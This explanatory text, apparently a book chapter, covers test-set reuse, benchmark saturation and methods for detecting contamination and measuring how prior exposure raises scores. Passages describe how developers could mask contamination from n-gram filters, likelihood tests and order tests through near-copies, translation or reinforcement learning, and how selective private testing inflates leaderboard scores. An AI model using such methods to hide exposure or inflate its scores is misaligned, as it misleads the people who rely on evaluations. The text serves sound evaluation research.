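| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 to 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

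original score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how much tuning on the original test set inflated the score on that set. The distribution gap is the difference in true accuracy between the two populations of images, and would exist even if nobody had reused the test set. Sampling error is about 1 point either way for 10,000 images, which is too small to matter much here.

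For a single model there is no way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Comparing many models helps, because later ones had benefited from more tuning on the same images. If they owed their gains to adaptive overfitting, those gains should have shrunk on new images. They grew instead. The scores fell close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × original score − 72.7

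ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

A CIFAR-10 model that gained one point on the old test therefore gained about 1.7 on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the distribution gap, and a further experiment supports this. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all with correctly labelled images, that differed only in how often workers had picked the images as showing the object. Average accuracy on the version with the least agreement among workers, which was closest to the original test set in level of agreement, was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On the version with the most agreement, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

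Some of the remaining drop arose because the images were matched on selection frequencies estimated from as few as ten workers each, so matched images could still differ in their true frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

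Adaptive overfitting could still account for part of that remainder if reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the ranking and the slope would then look just as they do. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably require a test set drawn at random from the original pool and hidden for years.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

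Kaggle competitions come close to that design. The organiser usually divides the test cases at random into a public and a private part, and entrants predict all of them without knowing which is which. They see their public score after each submission, but their private score only when the competition ends. Because the split is random, a systematic difference between the two scores points to adaptive reuse rather than a difference in distribution.

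In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of these, a line fitted through the scores of all submissions was close to the line on which public and private scores are equal. In the exception, the test data had not been split properly at random into public and private sets.

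They then looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest competitions, the public and private scores differed by about 1 point, but the public score was higher in only one of them. The competitions with larger gaps had non-random splits or very small samples. One test set contained recordings from only seven people, and another had 90 public cases.

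In a stricter analysis, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed for each submission. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the big competitions, especially among the top submissions. However, with some 200,000 test cases, even a tiny gap would rarely arise by chance, and entrants who use the same software produce similar errors. Some adaptive overfitting probably occurred, but it rarely changed accuracy by more than a percentage point.

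Even a one-point difference in score can decide a competition. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to semi-automatic tuning against the public score, which had a sharp peak that did not appear in the private data. A change of rank alone is weak evidence of overfitting, though, because, as Roelofs and colleagues note, random noise can reorder entrants when many have nearly equal scores. *MLE-bench* (2024) enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions and ranks them against the private scores, because its developers found that some human submissions had overfitted the public ones.

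### Why the damage was smaller than feared

The voting attack is the worst case, and ordinary research differs from it. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If they change course only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the noise that the attack exploits.

Recht and colleagues add that researchers choose from a narrow range of models. Before researchers test a model, they have usually trained it by standard methods on a fixed training set, and it has scored well on that set. This process would not produce 100 lists of random answers.

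Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, showed in theory and in experiments that image classifiers make similar predictions and that this keeps a test set useful for longer. If two models agree on 85% of cases, only the other 15% can separate their scores, so chance has less effect on the difference between them. High accuracy also reduces the effect of chance.

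A fourth explanation is the number of possible answers. Knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one only when there are two options. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that having more classes makes overfitting by reuse harder. This would help protect ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues had little evidence for choosing between the explanations they considered, and several may apply at once.

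All of them depend on how people ordinarily work. Kaggle also limits how often entrants may submit. A program that automatically searches for a higher test score, with no limit on submissions, is more like the attack than like the researchers in these studies.

### Many private variants, one public score

Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking of language models in which users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. The lack of a fixed list of questions makes memorising the test harder, but doesn't prevent a developer from trying many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test models privately and withhold scores they did not like, and that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

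If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their common true level. Readers could correct for that if they knew how many variants the company had tried, but the private tests were undisclosed. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would usually be genuine.

The paper also found unequal access to arena data, and estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of the total. Training on more arena data improved results on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. The paper interprets this as overfitting to the arena rather than a gain in general quality. The figure shows how much such data can help on arena-like prompts, but doesn't by itself rule out improvement elsewhere.

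The arena's operators disputed the criticism. They replied that any developer could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models, which outsiders could not test. That is a reason to withhold the scores of individual variants, but the operators could still publish how many variants were tested, which readers need to know to judge the selection effect.

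### Saturation is a different problem

A benchmark is *saturated* when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found high saturation in 29. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, and warned against relying on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful.

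Saturation and overfitting can occur separately. If five models can each solve 99% of a population of problems, a test drawn from it will be saturated, but their scores will be accurate. A hidden test set would give the same result. The majority vote that scores 60% has overfitted badly, even though the test is far from saturated. Hiding the test cases protects against inflated scores but can't keep a test difficult as models improve, so the saturation of private benchmarks is no evidence that hiding them fails to prevent inflated scores.

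The comparison is also weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been among the 29, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ on a benchmark of n items, and compute

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

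An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. The usual standard error divides by the number of questions, n, under the square root, but the paper divides by √n there so that the largest benchmarks don't dominate. This makes the scores look much noisier than they are. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the usual standard error, the index would be about 0.14, which is low. In the paper's own check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands when the usual standard error was used, although the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same.

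Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top models score about the same and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are level but not near the ceiling, they call it *stagnation*. The index doesn't distinguish between the two, because it is calculated with the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to avoid contamination, got an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%.

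Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Age had a modest effect: 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimisation against a fixed target may explain this, but models have also had more time to master older benchmarks. Leaderboard scores can't separate these explanations, but testing on new cases of the same kind and difficulty can, because only an overfitted model's score would fall.

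## Finding out whether a model has memorised particular test items

Testing a model on new cases can show that its score on an old test was too high, but not which of the old items it had seen. To identify those items, evaluators look for traces of them in the training data or in the model's output. Researchers use "memorised" for three different findings, and the available tests don't all detect the same one.

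### Three meanings of memorisation

The weakest finding is that the item was in the training data. Researchers call such an item a *member*, and a benchmark that contains members is *contaminated*. Membership alone does not show that the model memorised the item, because a model may retain nothing from a question that appeared once among billions of sentences.

A stronger finding is that the model does better on the item than it would have if the developers had left it out. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a definition:

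mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without case i]

Here A is the training procedure, S is the training set, h is the trained model, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and recorded answer of case i. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the random seed. Feldman suggests counting an answer as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Suppose a developer trains 100 models with a certain question in the data and 100 without it. If 95 of the models that saw the question answer it correctly, compared with 30 of those that didn't, the difference is 0.65 and the answer counts as memorised.

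For the lookup table of medians, the memorisation value averages 0.993 per stored example. The table's generalisation gap is also 0.993, because the mean memorisation value, averaged over possible training sets, equals the expected gap.

A high memorisation value isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Feldman argues that many data sets contain rare kinds of case with only one example each, and a model can do well on the next case of the same kind only if it memorises that example. If a test item has a high value, though, the model's answer to it is no longer evidence of how the model will do on new cases.

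The third finding is *extraction*, in which the model reproduces the item's text when given a suitable prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the term for text that is both memorised and obtainable in a realistic number of attempts. They computed the probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gives to 50-token passages of *The Da Vinci Code* (a token is a word or part of a word). Their baseline was a novel that the same author published after the model's training. Judged against this baseline, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing.

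These findings don't always occur together. A model may recite a question without knowing the answer, or recall only the answer. Only Feldman's quantity bears directly on the score, but measuring it requires many rounds of training with and without the item, which takes far too much computation for a large language model. Practical tests therefore check for membership or recitation instead.

### Searching the training data

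If the training data are available, evaluators can search them for the test items. Developers usually look for shared *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters and Llama 3's for shared runs of eight tokens, according to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025).

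In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the public training corpus of OLMo 2, an open language model, for the problems in MATH-500. The corpus contained a 15-word run from the middle of the problem for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to have one. It contained a 25-word run, which is very unlikely to match by accident, for 77 of the 219 problems long enough. A large collection of ordinary web text contained only 7 to 8% of the runs, so most of the exposure came from specialised mathematical data.

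Overlap searches produce both false positives and false negatives. Stock phrases match by accident. For example, "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in the same corpus. A reading test built on Wikipedia articles will match the data of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if the questions are absent. Searches can also miss a copy if its wording has changed slightly.

Liu and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce text that a search of its training data fails to find. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and collected about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. A model trained without any passage that shared five tokens in a row with a sequence still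 completed about 1%. They searched the original data for text similar to a few randomly chosen sequences that had survived filtering, and found near copies of each that the filter had missed. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals.

A developer could exploit this gap on purpose. Liu and colleagues also took texts too recent to be in the models' original training data, made many versions of each with about half the tokens replaced by random ones, and fine-tuned existing models on these versions. Even a model with half a billion weights could then reproduce an original text that had never appeared in full in its training data, and its developer could have honestly reported no n-gram overlap.

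### Planted canaries

A *canary* is a random sequence that a developer plants in the training data in order to check later whether the model remembers it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news. Any of a billion nine-digit numbers could have stood in that sentence, so the numbers they didn't choose serve as controls. The method goes like this:

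1. Write a sentence with a blank and fill the blank at random.
2. Insert the sentence into the training data, once or many times, and train the model as usual.
3. Rank all possible fillings by the probability that the trained model gives them.
4. Compute the exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible fillings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A number that the model never saw is as likely to rank in the top half as in the bottom half, so its typical exposure is about 1. Each additional unit of exposure halves the share of fillings that rank as high. The planted number ranked first, so its exposure is the maximum, log₂(10⁹), or 29.9. A rank of 1,000 would have given 19.9. The model gave the canary about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked filling, which differed from it in one digit. Scoring a billion fillings is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimate exposure by scoring a sample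 and fitting a curve to the scores.

Exposure can reveal memorisation that ordinary use of the model would not. The canary begins with 2, but the most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let the model continue would not have seen the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares the likelihoods of planted and unplanted codes in fine-tuned models for the same reason.

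Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They found no sign of memorisation for canaries that appeared once in a billion sequences. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which places it in the top thousandth of possible fillings but far from first.

Canaries measure how readily a training procedure memorises text of a given rarity, but they don't show whether a model has seen a benchmark published without one. Many benchmark builders now put a unique canary string in their files so that developers can recognise and filter out those files. This works only if every copy keeps the string, and someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably omit it.

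### Judging membership from likelihood

Outsiders seldom have the training data, but a *membership inference* test needs only the item and the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The simplest version flags an item if the model assigns its text an unusually high probability. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, because unseen text usually contains a few that the model assigns a very low probability. A stronger version, LiRA, compares the model with reference models trained for the purpose, some with the item and some without, which takes much more compute.

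These tests work poorly on single items. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. They attribute this to the combination of a huge data set with few passes through it, and to a blurred line between seen and unseen text. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled LiRA up to models with a billion weights. It detected members, but in practical settings its AUC for telling them from non-members stayed below 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5).

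Weak evidence about single items can become strong when pooled. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership tests work on language models when they pool many documents. A rough calculation shows why. If a test has an AUC of 0.55 and its scores follow bell curves, members score on average 0.18 standard deviations above non-members. That gap is too small to judge one question, but with 1,000 members and 1,000 comparable non-members, the difference between the two averages is about four standard errors.

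Membership tests should be evaluated on members and non-members that are otherwise comparable. Puerto and colleagues note that when these tests had seemed to work, it was usually because a flaw in the experiment let them use a shortcut. For example, if all the members are older than all the non-members, a test can succeed by picking up signs of the date.

### Completing a partial prompt

Another test gives the model the first part of an item and checks whether it reproduces the rest. In a result that Anand cites, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but almost never did so for problems published after its training. This comparison makes the evidence of memorisation strong, because the newer problems show how often the model can complete such text without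 having seen it.

Without that comparison, a completion can be very weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. It worked equally well on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training.

A model can sometimes reproduce a passage it has never seen, by prediction alone. One test of how often this happens used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the seen passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones. Prediction alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens instead of 10, the rates were 0.74%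 for seen passages and 0.04% for unseen ones.

A variant for multiple-choice tests hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. All three models guessed the hidden option correctly far more often on existing benchmarks than on questions newly generated for the study. They still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because lists of options tend to follow patterns. Such patterns, rather than memorisation, may also explain some of the correct guesses on existing benchmarks.

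Anand measured the errors of partial-prompt tests on seven open models. Besides exact matches, Anand used ROUGE-L, an overlap score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Some evaluators treat a score of 0.75 or more as a sign of memorisation. By that rule, whether a problem was flagged depended heavily on how much text remained to be completed. With 60% of each problem in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was flagged on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Across the seven models, problems with at most eight words left accounted for between half and three-quarters of all flags.

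To count false alarms, Anand used 60 recent problems from the AIME mathematics exam:

| Share of the problem in the prompt | False alarms, ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more | False alarms, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 13.1% | 8.6% |

Three of the seven models could have seen the 2025 problems. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but exact match with the longer prompt still had a false alarm rate of 6.2% on them. AIME problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", and a prompt with 80% of the problem may leave only that request for the model to complete.

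A flag is stronger evidence of memorisation when other models can't complete the same item. Anand kept only the flags on problems where models from other families had done badly. With 60% prompts, this reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 6–10% to less than 2% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. This supports the original suspicion about Qwen2.5 and removes most of the evidence against the other models.

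The test also seems to miss exposure. One of the seven models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, started out as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had recited more than half of MATH-500. After further training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly. It may have lost the ability to recite the problems but kept the benefit of having seen them, though the study doesn't rule out that it lost both. Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words to complete, putting no more than 60% of the item in the prompt, and treating a negative result as weak evidence.

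### Does the model prefer the published order?

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to pool evidence over a whole benchmark without any unseen items. Their method relies on the order of the items in the published file. If that order carries no meaning, the data set is *exchangeable*: every order was equally likely to be the published one. A model that never met the file then has no reason to favour its order over any other. The test is as follows:

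1. Join the items into one long text in the published order, and compute the probability that the model gives it.
2. Do the same for m random shuffles of the items.
3. Let c be the number of shuffles that the model finds likelier than the published order. Then

p = (c + 1)/(m + 1)

With 99 shuffles there are 100 orders in all. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. If it beats all 99 shuffles, c is 0 and p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four shuffles beat it, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The 1 added to c counts the published order itself. Without it, p would be 0 whenever the published order came first, even though that can happen by chance. Cooper and colleagues use the same formula to judge single passages, with unseen passages in place of the shuffles.

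With m shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so reaching one in a million would take at least 999,999 shuffles of a long text. Oren and colleagues therefore offer a faster version. It cuts the file into blocks, 50 in most of their experiments, and shuffles the items only within each block. For each block, it takes the log-probability of the published order and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffles. If the model never saw the file, these differences average zero, and a t-test checks whether they do.

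To find out what the test can detect, Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion weights. Three sets appeared once, and the faster test missed all three, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. The other seven appeared at least ten times, and all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a second experiment with fewer copies, detection became possible at two copies and fairly reliable at about four.

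They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, which is borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that any order of the items is equally likely, but real files often lack it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU were in a meaningful order, because models that could not have been trained on MMLU also gave that order a higher probability than shuffled ones. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), an evaluation across many languages, reports p-values below 0.001 for several data sets and three instruction-tuned models. One of these data sets, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If those questions are adjacent in the file, even a model that was not trained on it could give the published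 order a higher probability, so such a result should be checked against a model known not to have been trained on the file. The test also detects only copies that keep the items and their order largely intact.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is a reported problem that the project's programmers have since fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the model doesn't see then check that the problem, which made some of them fail on the old code, is solved and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the originals. The reports and fixes are public, so a developer who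 trains a model on GitHub may well train it on the answers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an automated search for this kind of contamination. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, tests and original fix. GPT-5 questioned three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

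All three models reproduced fixes or descriptions from memory for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a task about checking usernames, returned details of the description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another task and quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the description. This is weaker evidence, because the fragment already included the requirement that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and the fix does little more than check for a missing username.

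OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter named edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the project in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes instead of from the benchmark. The source makes little difference to the score, because either way the model had information that the task did not supply.

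OpenAI published examples but did not report what share of the 500 tasks each model remembered, or any results for tasks too recent for the models to have seen. The nearest thing to a control is a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found rarer and milder contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination and partly because some of its tests reject correct fixes. It advises benchmark builders to put their files behind passwords, and developers to filter strictly for canary strings.

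### How translation and further training hide exposure

Most of these tests look for the original wording, or for unusual confidence in it, so they can miss a model that was trained on translated test items. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions, and all four then scored higher on the English originals. A version of the Min-K% test had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44 on the English questions, which is worse than guessing. The test that hides a wrong option gave a clear signal for one model at most. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because fine-tuning on translations is a much more concentrated exposure than a few translated pages in a web crawl.

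Reinforcement learning can also hide memorisation from likelihood tests. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and kept the other half for comparison. Simple likelihood tests could then tell the halves apart with an AUC of about 0.73. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning on unrelated mathematics questions, the AUC was close to 0.5, which is chance level. In related runs, most of the score gained from training on the test questions survived reinforcement learning, so forgetting alone does not explain the drop in AUC.

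This is probably because reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its correct answers to unseen questions too, which shrinks the difference that the tests measure. Wang and colleagues trace this to *clipping*, a common safeguard that limits how much any one answer can change the model in a single step. The AUC of one likelihood test fell by 0.14 with clipping and by only 0.02 without it. They also took models that had already learned to reason at length and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with the reasoning written out. Almost every test then performed close to guessing.

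### What a positive and a negative result warrant

We can conclude from a positive result that the item, or a close copy, was in the model's training data if the same test gives far fewer positives on comparable material that can't have been in that data. Without that comparison, a positive result is grounds only for suspicion. Even with it, the result doesn't show that anyone added the item on purpose, or how much the score rose, which has to be measured separately.

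A negative result on a single item warrants almost nothing. The Wikipedia figures from Cooper and colleagues make it possible to calculate how little. Suppose that, before the test, a passage is as likely as not to have been in the training data. A match on 10 tokens then raises the probability to 7.54/(7.54 + 1.84), or 80%. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Text to reproduce | Probability that the model saw it, after a match | After no match |
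|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 80% | 48.5% |
| 50 tokens | 95% | 49.8% |

The 95% is probably too low, because the rate for unseen passages is based on a single match, and that passage turned out to have been in the training data.

A negative result is more informative when the evaluator knows what the test can detect. The order test found every test set that Oren and colleagues had planted in the training data ten times or more, so a clean result makes ten verbatim copies of a benchmark unlikely, at least for a similar model without later reinforcement learning. It doesn't exclude a single copy, a translation or a set of rephrased questions. An evaluator who needs to rely on the score still has to compare it with performance on items the model can't have seen.

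## Measuring how much prior exposure raises a score

Knowing that a model has seen a test item doesn't tell us how many points the item added to its score, because the model might have answered correctly anyway. The quantity of interest is

exposure effect = actual score − score the same model would have had without access to the items

The effect of prior exposure is the difference between a model's score after seeing the test items and the score it would have got without seeing them. Evaluators can't observe the second score, so they use a stand-in, such as the model's score on a new test or the score of a closely matched model trained without the items. The stand-in usually differs from the missing score for reasons other than exposure, and evaluators can easily mistake that difference for an exposure effect.

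### A new test matched to the old one

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, to test whether prior exposure had raised models' scores on GSM8K. If the two tests are equally hard, a model's GSM1k score estimates what it would have scored on GSM8K without exposure.

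Zhang and colleagues put most of their effort into meeting that condition. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. This step and an audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

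Several weak checks found no difference between GSM8K and GSM1k. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, but with so few people the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 problems. Two models trained on data older than GSM8K scored about the same on both tests. One of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on each, so its score could hardly have dropped even if GSM1k had been much harder.

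| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5% | 77.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

The 8.0-point drop is the largest among the 63 models in the paper's final version. Its standard error is about 1.9 points. By chance alone, the largest of 63 independent differences would be about 4.5 points, so at least some of the drops are real.

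The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can have seen the whole test and still have an exposure effect near zero.

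A drop can have causes other than exposure. Developers may have trained a model on similar problems, or picked the version with the best GSM8K score. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop.

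### Separating exposure from difficulty

A new test can be harder than the old one, as the rebuilt ImageNet test was. A model that has seen neither test can reveal how much harder the new one is. Suppose an exposed and an unexposed model take both:

| | Old test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Unexposed model | 65% | 61% | 4 |

Exposure can't explain the unexposed model's drop, so those 4 points are an estimate of the difference in difficulty. Subtracting them from the other model's drop leaves the exposure effect:

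(80 − 70) − (65 − 61) = 6 points

This *difference of differences* assumes that, without exposure, the harder items would have lowered both models' scores by the same number of points. That is implausible if the models differ greatly in ability. GPT-2 can't lose 4 points from a score of 1%, so using it for comparison would make any new test look as hard as the old one. The estimate also depends on the scale. If the harder items reduce both models' odds of a right answer by the same proportion, the exposed model would have scored 73.5% on the old test without exposure, and the effect is 6.5 points.

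The estimate is also noisy, because it combines four scores. With 1,000 questions in each test and independent errors, its standard error is 2.9 points, so an effect of 6 points is barely distinguishable from zero. The standard error is usually smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

The GSM1k results allow a comparison between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Claude 3 Haiku, which had similar scores on the older test, GSM8K. Llama scored 6.2 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Haiku scored 0.9 points lower. The difference between these drops is 5.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4.8. Outsiders don't know whether Haiku was trained on GSM8K. If it was, and this raised its score, 5.3 points would underestimate how much Llama gained from prior exposure.

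### Altered items and items dated after training

Scale AI spent about $180,000 on writing the 1,205 problems in GSM1k by hand. A cheaper method is to alter the old problems, for example with a program that keeps the wording and draws new numbers for every test, so that the memorised answer no longer applies. The altered problem may be harder than the original if the new numbers make the arithmetic awkward. Exposure may also still help the model if it has memorised the method or can recognise the problem in its new form.

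Evaluators can also use dates to find items that a model can't have seen. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. They recorded the date of each contest so that they could compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. If a developer had not published the cutoff, they used the model's release date.

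DeepSeek's base model with 33 billion weights solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's training data has a stated end of November 2023, and its scores fell on LeetCode problems from that month onwards. Codestral, a coding model, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

Exposure to LeetCode problems is the most likely explanation for the large drops. If the contests had simply become harder, GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models would probably have dropped too, but they showed no such break in the same months. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly stable for all models. This comparison is again a difference of differences, with two periods in place of two tests. Smaller changes from month to month are hard to interpret because the benchmark has only about 18 LeetCode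 problems per month, and a score of 60% on 18 problems has a margin of error of about 23 points.

Questions about future events are the strictest kind of dated item, because the answer doesn't exist when the model responds. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) gives this as the reason its benchmark, FutureEval, resists contamination. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The bots can't have closed that gap by memorising answers, though a bot with web access can still copy other people's forecasts.

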